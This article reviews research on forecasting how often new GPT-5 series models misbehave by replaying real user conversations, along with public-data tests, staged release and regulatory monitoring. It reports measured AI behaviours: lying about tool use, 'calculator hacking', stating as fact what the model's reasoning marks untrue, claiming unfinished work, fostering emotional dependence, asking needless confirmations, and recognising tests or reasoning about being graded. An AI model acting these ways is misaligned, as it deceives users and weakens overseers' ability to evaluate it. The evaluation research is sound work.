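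Williams and colleagues applied it to four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For the latest, GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These included disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

### How good the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know whether a fault will become more or less common. The researchers compared their simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and cover only disallowed content. Among 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%).

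Extremist content accounts for part of this difference. In three of the six cases that the challenging prompts got wrong, they had produced no extremist content from either the old model or the new one, so they gave no prediction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation still looks better, but the 13 cases with larger changes are too few to put much weight on the exact percentages.

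Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and real fault rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This scale treats an error from 1 to 2 like an error from 100 to 200, which makes sense when some faults are a hundred times as common as others. But when rates differ this much, any method that can tell common faults from rare ones will get a high correlation. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation, and about 0.87 for assuming that each fault would be as common as it was with GPT-5.2, the previous model.

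Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts formally, using a score that penalises a forecast for giving the real counts a low probability. The simulation did better than assuming last time's rates in 11 of 20 categories, which was no evidence that it was better overall (p = 0.66). It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least half, but in only three of the nine where they had not. This is somewhat reassuring, because developers most need a warning when rates change. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change, so a developer could not have used the simulation only where it works best.

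The table shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4 and three of the worst, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
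| Presenting as fact what its reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. A forecast that assumed the previous rate would have missed the increase.

The forecast was worst for calculator hacking (the last row), in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation forecast that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled, to 21 times the forecast rate. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

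They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, not to changes in what users asked. They had generated the test answers with different software from that used to serve real users. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without such differences. They say they have since fixed what they think was the main cause, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix worked.

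Less evidence supports the audit for new faults. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have discovered it before that model's release. But they already knew about it when they tested this, and it is only one example. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour occurring more than about 3 times per 100,000 answers. This assumes that the audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000.

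### When the forecasts were made, and by whom

The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the real results the next day, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit. But some of the forecasts they report were not ready when OpenAI decided to release the model. They later found and corrected two errors that had both favoured their method. The table shows the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if it were no better than the alternative.

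| Forecasts | Against last time's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release, the ones a developer could have used, did not clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the final result against challenging prompts does not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the data. Few developers publish this much about what went wrong, and doing so makes the rest of the paper more credible.

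OpenAI tested its own method on its own models, and one of those models did the grading. Using the same grader before and after release also hides some of the grader's mistakes. If it detects only half of the cases of a fault, it will do so both times, so both figures will be half the true values and the forecast will still look accurate.

The data also leave out a good deal of use. They come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and they exclude temporary chats, business accounts, the coding tool Codex, other companies' products built on OpenAI's models, and any conversation with an attached file. A hospital that wants to summarise patient letters would find little evidence in these data about how often the model makes things up.

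### Harder to recognise as a test

Replaying real conversations seems to solve much of the problem of models that recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether its own conversations came from a test. It said yes for about 5% of real conversations and for at least 98.9% in every group of traditional tests. It often recognised the tests by their exam-style questions or by requests for a file with a typical test name.

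The researchers also counted how often the model's reasoning mentioned that someone was testing its behaviour. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from tests of honesty and similar behaviour. The model reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 0.12% of real conversations and up to 76% of test samples. On all three measures, the simulation's rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

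For this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own users, so it had written the earlier answers itself. An unreleased model has to continue conversations that an older model began, and the comparison doesn't test whether it would detect that the earlier answers are not in its own style.

Tasks that involve tools are harder to replay. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and the files it worked on have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the result of each command, using about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of past commands and results, and read-only access to some services.

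They then showed a judge model a real session and a simulated one. The judge identified the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation ran without this help, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when it had all of it. This shows that one model could not reliably distinguish the full simulation from real sessions. The paper includes forecasts for GPT-5.5 made this way but does not compare them with what GPT-5.5 later did.

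### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has its users' private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. New models responded to about 100,000 of these conversations.

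The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was 2.4-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have more of a given fault 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside group could use WildChat as a rough guide to which faults are common, but it is not reliable enough to rank two similar models.

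The forecasts were much worse for faults in tool use and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. WildChat contains few such tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% of them the user only said hello.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge might favour models trained to follow the same policies. The ranking hardly changed when they used a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. Better evidence comes from a separate set of tests with a tool from Anthropic, in which 11 of the models ranked in almost the same order, though both methods may mostly measure how good the models are in general.

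### What a replay leaves out

A replay tests a new model on what people asked an old one. If the new model gains an ability, such as booking travel or running a laboratory robot, the old conversations will contain few requests for it. Williams and colleagues say their results do not show how well the method would work after such a sudden change. Use also shifts without a new model. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, though changes to the product's standing instructions may explain some of this.

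The user in a replay can't respond to the new model. Suppose someone asks for help with a headache, and the old model asks about other symptoms. The user replies that they also have a stiff neck, and the replay starts there. If the new model tends to reassure people without asking, real users will never mention the stiff neck, but the new model will still see that fact in the replay. Williams and colleagues saw no clear improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments. That may be true for most of the faults they tracked, but emotional dependence could take weeks of conversation to develop.

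Some effects can't be seen in any single answer. If a model writes 10,000 good job applications, a grader will find nothing wrong with any of them, but employers may stop reading applications that all sound alike. Schwartz and Waters describe a workplace study in which staff with AI tools took on more tasks and a wider range of work, and found their days more intense and fragmented. A test that checked only the AI's answers could have suggested that these staff were saving time.

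Schwartz and Waters propose to study such effects with large panels of people who use commercial AI systems for set tasks and describe how they adapt the systems or why they give up. They call the variety in how people use a system "user entropy" and argue that evaluators should measure it instead of treating it as noise. Their paper is a plan, so it is too early to say whether the results would predict anything better than a replay does.

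Simulations are also likely to miss very rare failures. As the rule of three suggests, a fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Developers therefore still need red teams and tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Staged release and monitoring

A developer can also release a new model to a few users first. If it chooses them at random and leaves the rest with the old model, the release is a randomised trial in real use. If it then gives the new model to further groups in random order, the release is close to a stepped-wedge trial.

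Even a small first stage would have exposed the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. In 100,000 answers, OpenAI would have expected about two cases of calculator hacking and seen about 35. That stage would be too small to reliably detect a fault that occurs once in 10 million answers. Its results would also be misleading if the first users were unusual, as "trusted partners" or paying enthusiasts probably are.

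Monitoring has to continue after the last stage. The British researchers could detect the effect of the machine upgrade because they counted how many women the AI would have called back. A hospital that uses a chatbot to draft letters may have no comparable count unless someone decides to keep one.

Laws require some monitoring, especially for medical AI. Ciurescu and colleagues report that American regulators have cleared AI for mammography mainly on the basis of tests with past images rather than results in patients. Manufacturers in the United States must then report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. They can also get advance approval for planned changes to an AI model, so that they do not need a new application for each one. European law classes these systems as high-risk and requires manufacturers to keep collecting evidence after the systems reach the market.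 Ciurescu and colleagues think most published evaluations would not satisfy this requirement.

The duties for general-purpose AI are lighter. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Such reports can alert officials to a disaster, but they would not show that a model had begun to lie about its tools three times as often.

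### Counting failures without knowing the exposure

Data from real use can also mislead if nobody knows how many chances there were for something to go wrong. Lin and colleagues describe two American data sources on self-driving cars. California required companies to report how often automated driving disengaged in their test cars, but the companies chose their own routes and conditions, and the reports left out some testing, such as driving on private roads. A national scheme collects crash reports, but some reports cover the same crash, some companies learn about crashes more easily than others, and the reports do not include the distance driven.

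Both sources are useful for spotting problems, but Lin and colleagues object to using them to rank companies. They recommend that anyone who makes such a comparison first state what counts as a failure, how much use the comparison covers and under what conditions. The self-driving car company Waymo could make a fairer comparison with human drivers because it knew its cars had driven 7.14 million miles without a person at the wheel. But Waymo had an interest in the result, and outsiders did not have the same data.

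The same is true of chatbots, and even a correct rate can mislead if it includes many people to whom the risk doesn't apply. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 answers. Most users have no such beliefs to reinforce, so the rate is higher among answers to people who express them. If those people receive one answer in 1,000, the model reinforces their beliefs in about 5% of the answers they get. If they receive one in 10,000, it does so in about half. A psychiatrist would need to know which of these is closer to the truth, but can't work that out from the published rate.
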